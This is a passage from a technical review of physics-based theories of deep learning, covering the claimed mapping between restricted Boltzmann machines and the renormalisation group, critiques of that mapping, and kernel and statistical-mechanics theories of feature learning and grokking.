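Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula cancels $H$ and leaves $\sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$ on the right-hand side, which is the probability of the hidden pattern $h$ in the RBM up to the constant $\mathcal Z$. The coarse-grained spins therefore have the same energy function as the RBM's hidden units, which is the exact mapping in the paper's title.

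### A chain and a grid

For a chain of spins, Mehta and Schwab could write down the network without training it. They connect every other visible spin to hidden units that stand in for the spins between them. The result is a zigzag in which each spin's neighbours lie in the other layer, as an RBM requires. Summing over the lower layer leaves the upper layer as a chain with a weaker coupling $J'$, where

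$$\tanh J'=\tanh^2 J.$$

This is another way of writing the rule given earlier for removing every other spin. A deep network whose weights in successive layers are the couplings found there (1, 0.66 and 0.35) therefore carries out the RG on this chain and leaves a coupling of 0.11 in its top layer. Mehta and Schwab point out the drawback that half of the visible spins have no connection to the hidden layer, so the network holds no information about them.

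A square grid has no such formula, so they trained a network and looked at what it had learned. It had 1,600 visible units, one for each spin on a 40 by 40 grid, and hidden layers of 400, 100 and 25 units. The training data were simulated magnets with $J=0.408$, a little hotter than the phase transition at $J\approx0.441$. (The main text gives 20,000 samples and the appendix gives 40,000.) An L1 penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of the weights, pushed most of them towards zero.

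Mehta and Schwab multiplied together the weight matrices of the layers below each hidden unit to find which spins it depended on. Each unit responded to a local block of spins. The blocks were about the same size within a layer and grew from one layer to the next. The network's wiring doesn't specify which spins are neighbours, so the blocks must have come from training. The 25 units in the top layer were enough to reconstruct the rough outline of a configuration.

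This is a real finding about hidden features, but the blocks have a simpler explanation than the RG. Neighbouring spins are the most strongly correlated, and the penalty leaves each unit with few connections. Connecting to a group of neighbouring spins is therefore close to the best way for a unit to help reproduce the data. Mehta and Schwab did not calculate how the couplings change from layer to layer, which is what the RG predicts.

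### What the exactness condition allows

We can check what exactness means for an RBM by summing over the hidden units:

$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)}=e^{H(v)}\sum_h e^{-E(v,h)}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $v$ exactly when the RBM gives each visible pattern its true probability, and we can set this value to 1 by adding a constant to the energy. So an RBM that reproduces the data perfectly always satisfies the condition, whatever its hidden units respond to. This is true even if it has more hidden units than visible ones and so does not coarse-grain.

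A two-spin example shows how much freedom this leaves. With a coupling of 1, the spins agree about 88% of the time, as calculated earlier. An RBM with one hidden unit and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ reproduces this exactly if $\tanh w_1\tanh w_2=\tanh 1$. If both weights are 1.34, the hidden unit takes a majority vote, and takes either value with equal probability when the spins disagree. If the weights are 3 and 1.01, the hidden unit matches the first spin more than 99% of the time. Both pairs of weights give the same visible statistics and satisfy the exactness condition, so neither criterion favours one feature over the other.

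De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, found a more drastic example. They took the probabilities $\rho(v)$ of the visible patterns and $\tilde\rho(h)$ of the hidden ones and multiplied them:

$$A(v,h)=\rho(v)\,\tilde\rho(h).$$

Summing over $h$ gives back $\rho(v)$, and summing over $v$ gives back $\tilde\rho(h)$, so $A$ satisfies all the equations that Mehta and Schwab use to match the two procedures. Yet its hidden spins are random and independent of the visible spins, so they carry no information about the input.

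An RBM that had learned to reproduce a magnet could not behave like this. Its visible units have no direct connections, so any correlation between them has to go through the hidden layer. But Mehta and Schwab note that their mapping does not depend on the form of the energy and holds for any Boltzmann machine. If the visible units can also connect to one another, they can reproduce the data while the hidden units do nothing, and the transformation is still exact. Hidden activity in an RBM is therefore tied to the input because of the network's wiring, not because of the mapping.

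De Mello Koch and colleagues then measured the correlations between hidden and visible units, which the equations do not determine. They trained a stack of two RBMs, with 1,024 visible units and hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, on 30,000 simulated magnets near the critical temperature. Most hidden units correlated with one patch of neighbouring spins, much as block averages do. In a larger RBM, some hidden units correlated with several separate patches, which never happens with block averaging.

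The two procedures differ more clearly in temperature. Block averaging of a simulated magnet roughly doubled the temperature each time, giving about 2.3, 4.8 and 11 after one, two and three steps. In a stack of three RBMs, the temperature jumped to a high value early and stayed there. When the input was above the critical temperature, the temperature even fell between the second hidden layer and the third. De Mello Koch and colleagues conclude that these mismatches call into question whether layers are RG steps, although they still think the connection deserves further study.

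### Flows towards the critical temperature

In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) got a sequence of steps out of an RBM in another way. They passed spin configurations from the visible layer to the hidden layer and back, up to 1,000 times, and tracked the configurations' temperature. They called this the RBM flow. To estimate the temperature, they trained a separate network on configurations labelled with the temperature at which they were generated.

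The square-grid magnet has its phase transition at a temperature of about 2.27. Under the RG, a magnet slightly hotter than this looks hotter after every step, and a slightly colder one looks colder, so the critical temperature repels the flow. Iso and colleagues expected an RBM that coarse-grains to show the same behaviour, but their main result was that configurations starting from temperatures of 0 and 6 drifted towards the critical temperature and stayed there.

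What the RBM had seen in training, and how many hidden units it had, changed the outcome. All of these RBMs had 100 visible units:

| Temperatures in the training data | Hidden units | Where the flow ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 16 to 100 | critical temperature |
| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | beyond the critical temperature, towards infinity |
| 4 to 6 | 64 or 225 | infinity |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | 0 |

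These interventions are evidence against reading the flow as renormalisation. The magnet and the blocking rule determine the direction of an RG flow, so changing the mix of examples in the dataset would not change it.

The RBM's reconstructions still moved towards the critical temperature when Iso and colleagues left out the training data at 2.25 and 2.5, so the RBM was not just copying critical examples. To explain this, they conjecture that it learns features from every training temperature and adds all of them to each reconstruction. Only critical configurations, which have clusters of every size, can take on this mixture of features without changing. They suspect that the larger hidden layers also learn noise, which looks like high temperature.

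The temperature reading itself is open to doubt. A network trained only on real magnets has to assign some temperature to any pattern, including patterns that no magnet would produce. De Mello Koch and colleagues tested the configurations more thoroughly, using an RBM with 100 visible and 81 hidden units that they trained on 20,000 samples at each of 60 temperatures. At the critical point, the correlation between two places a distance $r$ apart should fall as

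$$\frac{1}{r^{2\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is 1/8 for the spins and 1 for the local energy, which measures how well a spin agrees with its neighbours. At four times the distance, the correlation between spins is still about 71% as large, while the correlation between energies is down to 6%. The energies are therefore the better check on fine detail.

The RBM flow reproduced the spin exponent. An estimate from the average magnetisation settled at 0.125 after 26 passes, and estimates from the spatial correlations fell just below and just above that value on either side of the critical temperature. The energy exponent did not settle at any of the three temperatures tried. The small grid does not explain this, because simulated magnets of the same size gave 0.126 for the spin exponent and 1.02 for the energy exponent, both close to the exact values. The patterns therefore resemble a critical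 magnet at large scales but not in fine detail, a difference the thermometer did not detect.

### Who decides what is relevant

Two years after the mapping appeared, an early draft of Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (published in 2017) also raised a more basic objection to it. In its narrow form, the objection was that a transformation can preserve the free energy and still give the wrong distribution for the data. For example, a single visible spin with no preferred direction is up half the time. We can add a hidden spin, an energy term of strength 1 that favours the visible spin pointing down, and a constant that restores the original free energy. The visible spin is then up only 12% of the time. Lin and colleagues show that even the derivatives of the free energy can match, and with them the average energy, the magnetisation and every other large-scale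 quantity.

In their *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016), Schwab and Mehta replied that they agreed and had never claimed otherwise. Their exactness condition is stricter than equality of free energies, and the tilted spin violates it. They admitted that an "if and only if" in the 2014 paper should have been a one-way implication, and that this error might have caused the misunderstanding. They declined to comment on the draft's other claims about networks and the RG.

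Those other claims are the ones that matter for learned features. Lin and colleagues answered that the stricter condition is still too weak, because any two systems that do not interact satisfy it. By that standard, they wrote, "a cat in a thermal bath is a renormalized dog". The product distribution of de Mello Koch and colleagues is an example of the same loophole.

Lin and colleagues' main argument is that a physicist who renormalises a magnet has already decided to keep the magnetisation, the specific heat and other large-scale quantities and to discard the rest, whereas an unsupervised network has no basis for determining which regularities in raw data are features and which are noise. They conclude that renormalisation is a special case of supervised learning. They allow an exception for the multi-scale entanglement renormalisation ansatz (MERA), a method from quantum physics in which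 the special structure of the network makes every fit a renormalisation.

Iso and colleagues agree that someone interested in short wavelengths would want to keep exactly what the RG discards, so judging relevance requires a prior bias. But they point out that an unsupervised network still extracts some features, and that one can study what they are. Mehta and Schwab had themselves noted in 2014 that in supervised tasks the problem determines what is relevant. The remaining disagreement is about whether training an RBM to reproduce its data happens to favour large-scale features, which has to be tested by experiment because the mapping doesn't determine the answer.

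### Training a block on its surroundings

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, built the choice of what to keep into the training objective. They divide a system into a small block, its surroundings, and a buffer zone between them. Hidden units receive input only from the block, but training rewards them for what they reveal about the surroundings $e$. The reward is the mutual information,

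$$I(h:e)=\sum_{h,e}P(h,e)\ln\frac{P(h,e)}{P(h)\,P(e)},$$

which is zero if knowing $h$ is no help in guessing $e$. The buffer keeps short-range correlations from counting. Hidden units that toss coins, which passed the exactness test, get the lowest possible score here.

To estimate the mutual information, Koch-Janusz and Ringel train two ordinary RBMs to model the data, one on the block alone and one on the block together with its surroundings. They then adjust the weights of a third network to increase the estimate. For a 2 by 2 block of the square-grid magnet and one hidden unit, the weights came out equal on all four spins, reproducing Kadanoff's majority rule. With four hidden units, each unit coupled to a different spin, as expected when nothing has to be discarded.

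The magnet is an easy case because its coarse-grained variables are also spins. Koch-Janusz and Ringel therefore also tried dimers, which are like dominoes that each cover two neighbouring points of a grid and together cover every point once. Physicists had used a series of mathematical mappings to discover that the large-scale behaviour of dimers depends on quantities resembling the vertical and horizontal components of an electric field. Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave the network only sample coverings. One of its two hidden units came to respond to the vertical field and the other to the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields.

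They then added pairs of spins as a distraction, with a strong coupling within each pair and no effect on anything else. The pairs formed a conspicuous pattern, but it carried no information about distant parts of the system, and the network gave them weights of zero. An RBM trained to reproduce the data would have to reproduce the pairs too.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel report that, on the dimer model, standard RBM training finds features orthogonal to those their method finds. They conclude, contrary to Mehta and Schwab's suggestion, that RBMs trained by minimising the KL divergence do not in general perform the RG. *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* describes their work more mildly, as confirming a strong association between the RG and deep learning and finding only that practical methods are lacking.

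When they repeated the procedure on magnets of 128 by 128 spins, the flow correctly moved away from the critical temperature on both sides and located that temperature to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent $\nu$, which sets how fast the range of correlations grows near the transition, at 1.0 ± 0.15, where the exact value is 1. The network was not given either number, so this is a quantitative success of the kind that the 2014 mapping lacked.

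However, this success came from a purpose-built method, not from deep learning in general. Physicists have since developed the method for their own problems. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) analysed this kind of coarse-graining in regular and disordered systems, and *Statistical Physics through the Lens of Real-Space Mutual Information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues) presented a newer algorithm.

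### Data without distance

Dividing a system into a block and its surroundings requires a notion of distance. Magnets and photographs have one, but a table of medical records does not, because its columns can be put in any order. De Mello Koch and colleagues note that it may be unclear what locality means for general data, which makes it hard to say whether a coarse-graining resembles the renormalisation group.

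Suppose we shuffle the positions of the 1,600 spins in Mehta and Schwab's data, using the same shuffle for every sample. Their RBM connects every visible unit to every hidden unit, so it would learn just as well, and each hidden unit would respond to the same spins as before. But those spins would now be scattered across the grid instead of forming a block. The network detects groups of correlated inputs, and these form blocks only because a magnet's strongest correlations are between neighbours.

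Even with photographs, the important scale depends on the question. Iso and colleagues observe that a very blurred picture of a cat is still recognisable as an animal, but may be impossible to tell from a dog. Repeated blurring would therefore remove the detail a classifier needs to distinguish cats from dogs. The RG also requires the system to keep the same form from one step to the next, with only the values of the couplings changing, because otherwise there is no flow. Ordinary training does not impose this condition on the hidden layers.

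One can still compare how information changes from step to step without referring to distance. In *Towards quantifying information flows*, Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) calculated the KL divergence over successive RG steps in magnets and over successive layers of a feedforward network, and found qualitatively identical behaviour. The similarity is suggestive, but many procedures that discard detail one step at a time could produce similar curves. Other uses of renormalisation do not require layers to be steps. Researchers have applied it to learning curves, as in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, and to grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

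Lin and colleagues replace spatial scale with a more general idea they call information distillation. They suppose that data arise through a series of stages. For example, a choice between cat and dog leads to a body shape and posture, these lead to an image, and a final stage adds a background. They prove that if each stage depends only on the one before, an ideal observer can work backwards one stage at a time, keeping at each step only the information relevant to the earlier stage. Renormalisation is then the special case in which the discarded information is small-scale detail.

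This gives a reason for depth that applies to any data that arise in stages. A network that follows the stages can be far smaller than one that does everything at once. For example, Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying 32 numbers in a single hidden layer takes $2^{32}$ units, or about 4.3 billion, whereas a deep network can do it to good accuracy with 160. These results show how few units a network can need, but not whether training will find such a network. They also don't determine which features a layer will represent, because any recoding of the layer's activity that loses no information would serve the ideal observer equally well.

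## Calculating learned features from ensembles of networks

Physics also supplies methods of calculation, which can work whether or not a network resembles a magnet. Physicists studying a gas average over all the states it could be in instead of following each molecule. Theorists can similarly imagine training many networks on one task, each with its own random noise, and calculate what the hidden layers look like on average.

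These calculations usually give a kernel, which here means the similarity between the hidden activity that two inputs produce. Networks with the same loss can have different kernels. In the two exclusive-or networks described earlier, the kernel for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) is calculated by multiplying their hidden activities unit by unit and adding up the products. It is 1 in network A, where both inputs turn on the same unit, and 0 in network B, where they turn on different units.

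### A Boltzmann distribution over weights

Take gradient descent and add random noise and weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In continuous time, the weights $\theta$ then change according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\left(L+\frac{\kappa}{2g}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right)+\xi(t).$$

Here $L$ is half the sum of the squared errors on $P$ training examples, $\xi$ is noise of strength $\kappa$, and $g$ sets how large the weights would be without any data. As *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* sets out, after long enough training the weights follow the distribution

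$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{L}{\kappa}-\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2g}\right).$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy and $\kappa$ as temperature, and weight decay adds the second term. It is also a Bayesian posterior, which describes what someone should believe about the weights after seeing the data if they had expected normally distributed weights of variance $g$ and measurement noise of variance $\kappa$.

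Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and outputs $w$ whatever the input, and all $P$ examples have the target $y$. The exponent is then $-P(w-y)^2/2\kappa-w^2/2g$, and the average weight is

$$\bar w=\frac{g}{g+\kappa/P}\,y.$$

With $g=\kappa=1$, the network gets halfway to the target after one example and 99% of the way after 100.

A network with a hidden layer is harder to solve because its output is not a linear function of its weights. The calculation becomes simple again if the layer is infinitely wide. Before training, the output is then a sum of infinitely many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem it follows a normal distribution. The outputs for any set of inputs are jointly normal, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Its covariance $K(x,x')$, called the kernel, is proportional to the average product of the hidden activities for $x$ and $x'$. For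 deeper networks, Huang and Deng give a formula that calculates each layer's kernel from the kernel of the layer below, so the architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine the last kernel.

We can write any function of the input as a sum of the kernel's modes, which are patterns that the kernel merely multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. If a kernel on the clock face depends only on how far apart two hours are, its modes are the waves described earlier. Let $f_k$ be the amount of mode $k$ in the network's output and $y_k$ the amount in the target. For fairly strong noise, and averaging over possible training sets, the probability of an output is proportional to

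$$\exp\left(-\frac12\sum_k\frac{f_k^2}{\lambda_k}-\frac{P}{2\kappa}\sum_k(f_k-y_k)^2\right).$$

Each mode poses the single-weight problem again, with $\lambda_k$ in place of $g$, and so

$$\bar f_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa/P}\,y_k.$$

If $\lambda_k=1/k^2$, $\kappa=1$ and $P=100$, the network learns 99% of mode 1, 50% of mode 10 and 1% of mode 100. Four times as many examples would move the 50% point from mode 10 to mode 20.

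Gradient descent without added noise has a similar limit. Its kernel is the tangent kernel described earlier, which compares how weight changes affect the network's outputs on two inputs. In an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling of the weights, this kernel does not change during training. Simon and colleagues report that, given the structure of the input data, one can accurately predict such a network's test error on any target.

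### What a fixed kernel leaves out

A fixed kernel depends on the architecture and the starting weights, but not on the labels. An infinitely wide network trained to sort photographs by animal would therefore end up with the same similarities between photographs in its hidden layers as one trained to sort them by time of day.

In a very wide layer, no unit has to change much for the output to change. If each of $N$ hidden units has an output weight of about $1/\sqrt N$, and every activity shifts by $1/\sqrt N$ in the direction that helps, the output shifts by $N\times 1/\sqrt N\times 1/\sqrt N=1$. With 10,000 units, each activity moves by only 0.01. As $N$ goes to infinity, this movement vanishes, but the network can still learn. If the output weights are about $1/N$ instead, each activity has to move by about 1 to shift the output by the same amount. With this scaling, even infinitely wide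 networks learn features.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to match a smaller network with three. When they multiply its output by 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the smaller network's three directions. When they multiply the output by 30, the loss still falls but the weights barely move.

Keeping the kernel fixed can lead to much higher error. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared trained networks with their own tangent kernels. On staircase functions, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new input (as in $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$), the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernels' with more than about 1,000 examples. On small colour photographs, the two performed about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples.

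### Kernels that change during training

The Gaussian-process limit keeps the training set the same size while the network grows without end. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, let both grow at a fixed ratio $\alpha=P/N$, and solved the deep linear network exactly. They sum over all possible weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each step, the expression for the remaining layers has the same form as before, except that a factor $u$ multiplies the kernel. For one hidden layer and vanishing noise, $u$ satisfies

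$$1-\frac{u}{\sigma^2}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{r}{u}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the size of the weights and $r$ is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs vary little. With $\sigma^2=1$ and half as many examples as units, $u$ is 1 for $r=1$ and about 1.69 for $r=4$.

Multiplying a whole kernel by $u$ does not favour any feature over another. In the noiseless case it does not even alter the average prediction, only how much the trained networks differ from one another. But Li and Sompolinsky also calculated the average kernel of each hidden layer $\ell$, and there the task does leave a trace. For examples $\mu$ and $\nu$ with labels $y_\mu$ and $y_\nu$,

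$$\langle K_\ell\rangle_{\mu\nu}=\sigma^{2\ell}\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{\ell}(K_0)_{\mu\nu}+\frac{m_\ell}{N}\,y_\mu y_\nu .$$

The first term is the similarity of the inputs. The second term makes examples with the same label more alike and examples with opposite labels less alike. It is smaller by a factor of $N$, because a layer has about $N^2$ weights and the data impose only $P$ conditions on them. Its share grows from layer to layer.

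Li and Sompolinsky tested this on a linear network with three hidden layers, trained on four kinds of handwritten digit grouped into two pairs. The network had to output both the digit and its pair. In both simulation and theory, the learned part of the kernel showed blocks for the pairs with smaller blocks for the digits inside them, and the smaller blocks faded in the deeper layers. In a synthetic task, one of the two labels depended on a direction in which the inputs varied only a tenth as much as in other directions, and the learned part of the hidden kernel showed no sign of that label. They had to choose a very small $\sigma$ to make the learned part visible. They also used an informal argument to extend the theory to ReLU networks, and found that it worked well at modest depth as long as the layers were not too narrow.

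The review *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) sorts theories by whether training rescales the kernel or changes its shape, and calls the second kind adaptive. In *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021) developed an adaptive theory for nonlinear networks of large but finite width. They argue that the layers affect one another only through their kernels. Across trained networks, the total input to a hidden unit still has an almost normal distribution, but its covariance has adapted to the task.

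In this theory the kernel stretches along whatever error remains. Let $\delta$ be the list of errors on the training examples, divided by $\kappa$. If the last hidden layer is linear and $\delta$ lies along a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$, that eigenvalue becomes approximately

$$\lambda'=\frac{\lambda}{1-\chi},\qquad \chi=\frac{\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{N}.$$

If $\chi=\tfrac12$, the eigenvalue doubles, and the network learns 67% of a mode when a fixed kernel would have learned 50% of it. The remaining error in turn depends on the adapted kernel, so one has to solve for both together. Seroussi and colleagues find that $\chi$ is proportional to the training error times $P^2/N$. With $P=1{,}000$ examples and $N=10{,}000$ units, $P^2/N$ is 100 even though $1/N$ is only 0.0001, so a very wide network can still be far from the fixed-kernel limit.

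Their first test used networks with two hidden layers and 512 or 1,024 random inputs, labelled by a tiny network of the same type. As the networks and data grew, the most variable combination of first-layer weights came closer to a normal distribution, as the theory requires. These networks learned features noticeably only when the output was scaled down. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that scaling down the output increases the error signal that travels backwards through the network, which makes the kernels of all the hidden layers adapt more strongly.

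In 2025 a group of physicists proposed a multi-scale adaptive theory that combines kernel rescaling and kernel adaptation. For the average output of a linear network, adapting the kernel has the same effect as rescaling it. In general, though, adaptation picks out particular directions, which rescaling cannot do.

We need the distribution of a single unit's weights to determine what that unit responds to. Even an adapted kernel is not enough, because rotating the axes of a hidden layer changes what each unit responds to but leaves every similarity in the kernel unchanged.

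### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated this distribution for two small models. In the first, a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units and $d$ random inputs learns a target that depends on a single direction $w^*$:

$$y=z+\epsilon\,(z^3-3z),\qquad z=w^*\cdot x .$$

The linear part is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. The order parameter is the overlap $\Phi=w\cdot w^*$ between the weights $w$ of one hidden unit and the target's direction. Rubin and colleagues show that for large networks each unit behaves independently, given the average behaviour of the rest, and has overlap $\Phi$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-S(\Phi)}$, where

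$$\frac{S(\Phi)}{d}=\frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2}-\frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{q}\left(b-\frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{q}\right)^2,\qquad q=1+2\sigma_w^2+2\Phi^2 .$$

The first term comes from weight decay, with $\sigma_w^2$ setting the size of the weights, and it favours zero overlap. The second favours overlap that would reduce the remaining errors, $b$ in the linear part of the target and $c$ in the cubic part. Its strength is

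$$u=\frac{P^2\sigma_a^2}{\kappa^2\,d\,N},$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the output weights. This $u$ is unrelated to the factor in the linear theory. Doubling the number of examples quadruples it, and doubling the width halves it. Because $S$ is proportional to $d$, a network with many inputs has nearly all its units close to the lowest minima of $S$. As $u$ increases, the network passes through three phases:

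- In Gaussian feature learning (GFL), the lowest minimum is at $\Phi=0$. The kernel adapts gradually, but no unit specialises.
- In the first Gaussian-mixture phase (GMFL-I), minima near $\Phi=1$ and $\Phi=-1$ have become as deep as the one at zero. Some units specialise in the target's direction while the others stay unspecialised.
- In the second Gaussian-mixture phase (GMFL-II), the minimum at zero no longer counts, and all the units have specialised.

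In the magnet described earlier, the average spin grows smoothly from zero once the temperature is low enough. Here the new minima appear far from zero, so the transition is first-order, like the condensation of steam, and the mixed phase corresponds to droplets in vapour. When a few units specialise, they reduce the error, which weakens the pull on the remaining units. Specialised and unspecialised units therefore coexist over a range of $u$.

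Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, the smallest with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. For $\epsilon=-0.3$, the theory predicts a transition at $u\approx30.2$, which corresponds to a noise level of $\kappa\approx0.18$ at the smallest size. The networks began to learn the cubic part at about that level, and the change became sharper as they scaled everything up. The measured distribution of $\Phi$ agreed well with the calculated one, apart from discrepancies near the transition that they attribute to finite size. The theory thus gives a numerical prediction about hidden units in trained networks, which comparisons with spin glasses did not provide.

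They estimate that a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, because it has to consider every cubic function of 150 inputs. The networks learned it from 3,000. They attribute this to the linear part revealing the direction $w^*$, which the hidden units can then use to learn the cubic part. They add that proving this advantage needs further work.

Their second model is modular addition, where the order parameter is the strength of one Fourier frequency in a unit's weights. For $p=401$, the mixed phase begins at $\kappa\approx0.227$ and ends at $\kappa\approx0.175$, and the error falls by 30% in between. These numbers come from solving the equations, not from training networks, and the calculation includes an extra penalty on the weights chosen to keep the frequencies independent.

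It is less clear that either calculation explains grokking. Rubin and colleagues vary the noise, the width or the amount of data and look at fully trained networks, whereas grokking usually means a delay during training. They also replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which they acknowledge removes the gap between training and test accuracy. However, they find the same feature learning in finite data sets that have such a gap. The theory therefore explains why useful features can appear suddenly, but not why they appear so long after the network has fitted its data.

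Physicists also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that some researchers describe it as the slow relaxation of a glass, and that a delay followed by a sharp change need not imply any particular kind of transition. It proposes measuring a property of the hidden layers at several system sizes and ruling out a smooth change before testing whether the transition is first-order.

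### Ordinary training is not sampling

All these calculations except the tangent-kernel limit assume that training has reached equilibrium under noise of equal strength in every direction. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from random batches, and its strength varies with the direction and the current weights. Huang and Deng explain that one can define an effective temperature, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, but that the weights need not settle into a Boltzmann distribution and can keep circulating even after the loss has stopped falling.

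There is some evidence that the approximation is still useful. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, studied networks whose output does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same number, as roughly happens when layers normalise their activity. Assuming equal noise in all directions, they derive a Boltzmann distribution and a version of the ideal gas law,

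$$pV=RT .$$

The pressure $p$ is the strength of weight decay, the volume $V$ is half the squared length of the weight vector, and $R$ is a constant set by the number of weights. At a fixed temperature, doubling the weight decay should halve the squared length. In the reported experiments, the entropy of trained networks, which measures how widely the weights spread, changes with the learning rate and weight decay much as the theory predicts. These results support assigning a temperature to the weights, but they don't concern hidden features.

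Another answer is to drop the assumption of equilibrium and follow training step by step. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), by Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan, does this with dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists first developed for spin glasses and similar systems. The method replaces a very wide layer with one representative unit, which receives random input and a signal that depends on its own past. This unit's statistics determine the kernels, which in turn determine the statistics of its input, so one can guess the kernels, simulate the unit, recalculate the kernels and repeat until they stop changing. This gives a kernel for each hidden layer at each moment of training, without building a large network. But the theory describes the infinite-width limit, and Huang and Deng say that no one yet has a quantitative theory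 of the crossover between lazy and feature-learning regimes in realistic networks of finite width.

### Shallow models and simple data

The solved examples are also much simpler than the networks people use. Most have one or two hidden layers, and their inputs are often unstructured random numbers. Rubin and colleagues believe their approach extends to deeper networks, because the formalism behind it covers any number of layers. A newer proposal, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), addresses depth explicitly, describing learning as a series of kernels, one per layer. Each layer selects simple combinations of the features below it, choosing those whose squares correlate best with the label. Exclusive or shows why the squares matter. If the two inputs are ±1, neither is correlated with the answer, but the square of their sum is 4 when they agree and 0 when they differ. A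 layer built by this rule would pick out the sum or the difference.

Simon and colleagues make the broadest case for such simple models, arguing that a "learning mechanics" is emerging. It would predict averages over many weights and examples, and experiments could prove it wrong. They write that many theorists believe a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would refute this belief.

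Simon and colleagues argue that partial theories are already useful, in reply to the objection that today's theories deal with systems far simpler than language models. Their best example comes from infinite-width theory. If engineers scale the starting weights and learning rates with width in the way that preserves feature learning, the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider, so they can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. This shows that the theory is right about how much the hidden layers should change during training, but it does not reveal which features they learn. Simon and colleagues also admit that the theory does not fully account for this success, since the width of practical networks is far smaller than the number of training examples.

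They also point to a regularity in the features of real networks that theorists can so far explain only in part. After training, the first-layer weights $W_1$ approximately satisfy

$$W_1^{\top}W_1\propto\left\langle\nabla_x f\,(\nabla_x f)^{\top}\right\rangle,$$

where $\nabla_x f$ is the slope of the output with respect to the input and the brackets average over the data. In other words, the first layer responds most strongly to the input directions that most affect the answer. If only the first of 100 inputs mattered, the matrix on the right would have a single non-zero entry. The rule is inexact, but it often predicts the most important directions with striking accuracy.

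They concede that existing models of nonlinear learning each cover only part of it, and that a purely quantitative theory would be too low-level to explain what features mean. They leave that to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. They compare that field to biology and their own mechanics to physics.

### Changed features and useful features

Theories of adapting kernels can be used to calculate how hidden layers change, but Göring and colleagues argue that the size of this change and the quality of the learned features can vary independently. They define the usefulness of learned features as the test error of the tangent kernel minus the test error of the network. They trained networks on data with either true or shuffled labels. Nothing learned from shuffled labels can help with new examples, so a good measure of useful features should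 separate the two cases.

The usual measures mostly failed to distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled ones. In a convolutional network trained on colour photographs, the tangent kernel changed in a similar way with both. On staircase functions, it changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference while barely affecting the test error. The number of modes of the last hidden layer's kernel needed to account for 95% of the output did not distinguish the two either.

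These experiments show that the amount a network's hidden layers change is a poor guide to generalisation. A network can change them a great deal to memorise, and it can generalise well with little change if its starting kernel already suits the task. Learned features can still matter, because the same paper finds that networks can outperform their tangent kernels by orders of magnitude. The criticism also applies less to a theory that predicts the direction of change. The order parameter of Rubin and colleagues measures overlap with the direction that determines the target, and shuffled labels would have no such direction. But calculating it requires knowing that direction beforehand, and nobody knows it for photographs or text.

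## Deep networks as builders of invariance

We know some changes to a photograph that don't affect what it shows, even though we don't know beforehand which combination of pixels determines that. A cat shifted two pixels to the left or stretched by 1% is still a cat. Several theories of deep learning start from this kind of knowledge and hold that depth serves to remove variation that doesn't matter to the task while keeping the variation that does. Removing variation is easy by itself, since a network that outputs zero for every picture is perfectly invariant, but it is hard to do so while still telling different things apart.

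### Why the Fourier transform fails

Shifting a picture changes only the phases of its Fourier waves, so the sizes of the waves are invariant. But the sizes alone leave out too much. Bruna and Mallat point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) that a single sharp spike and a chirp (a tone of steadily rising pitch) have waves of the same size at every frequency.

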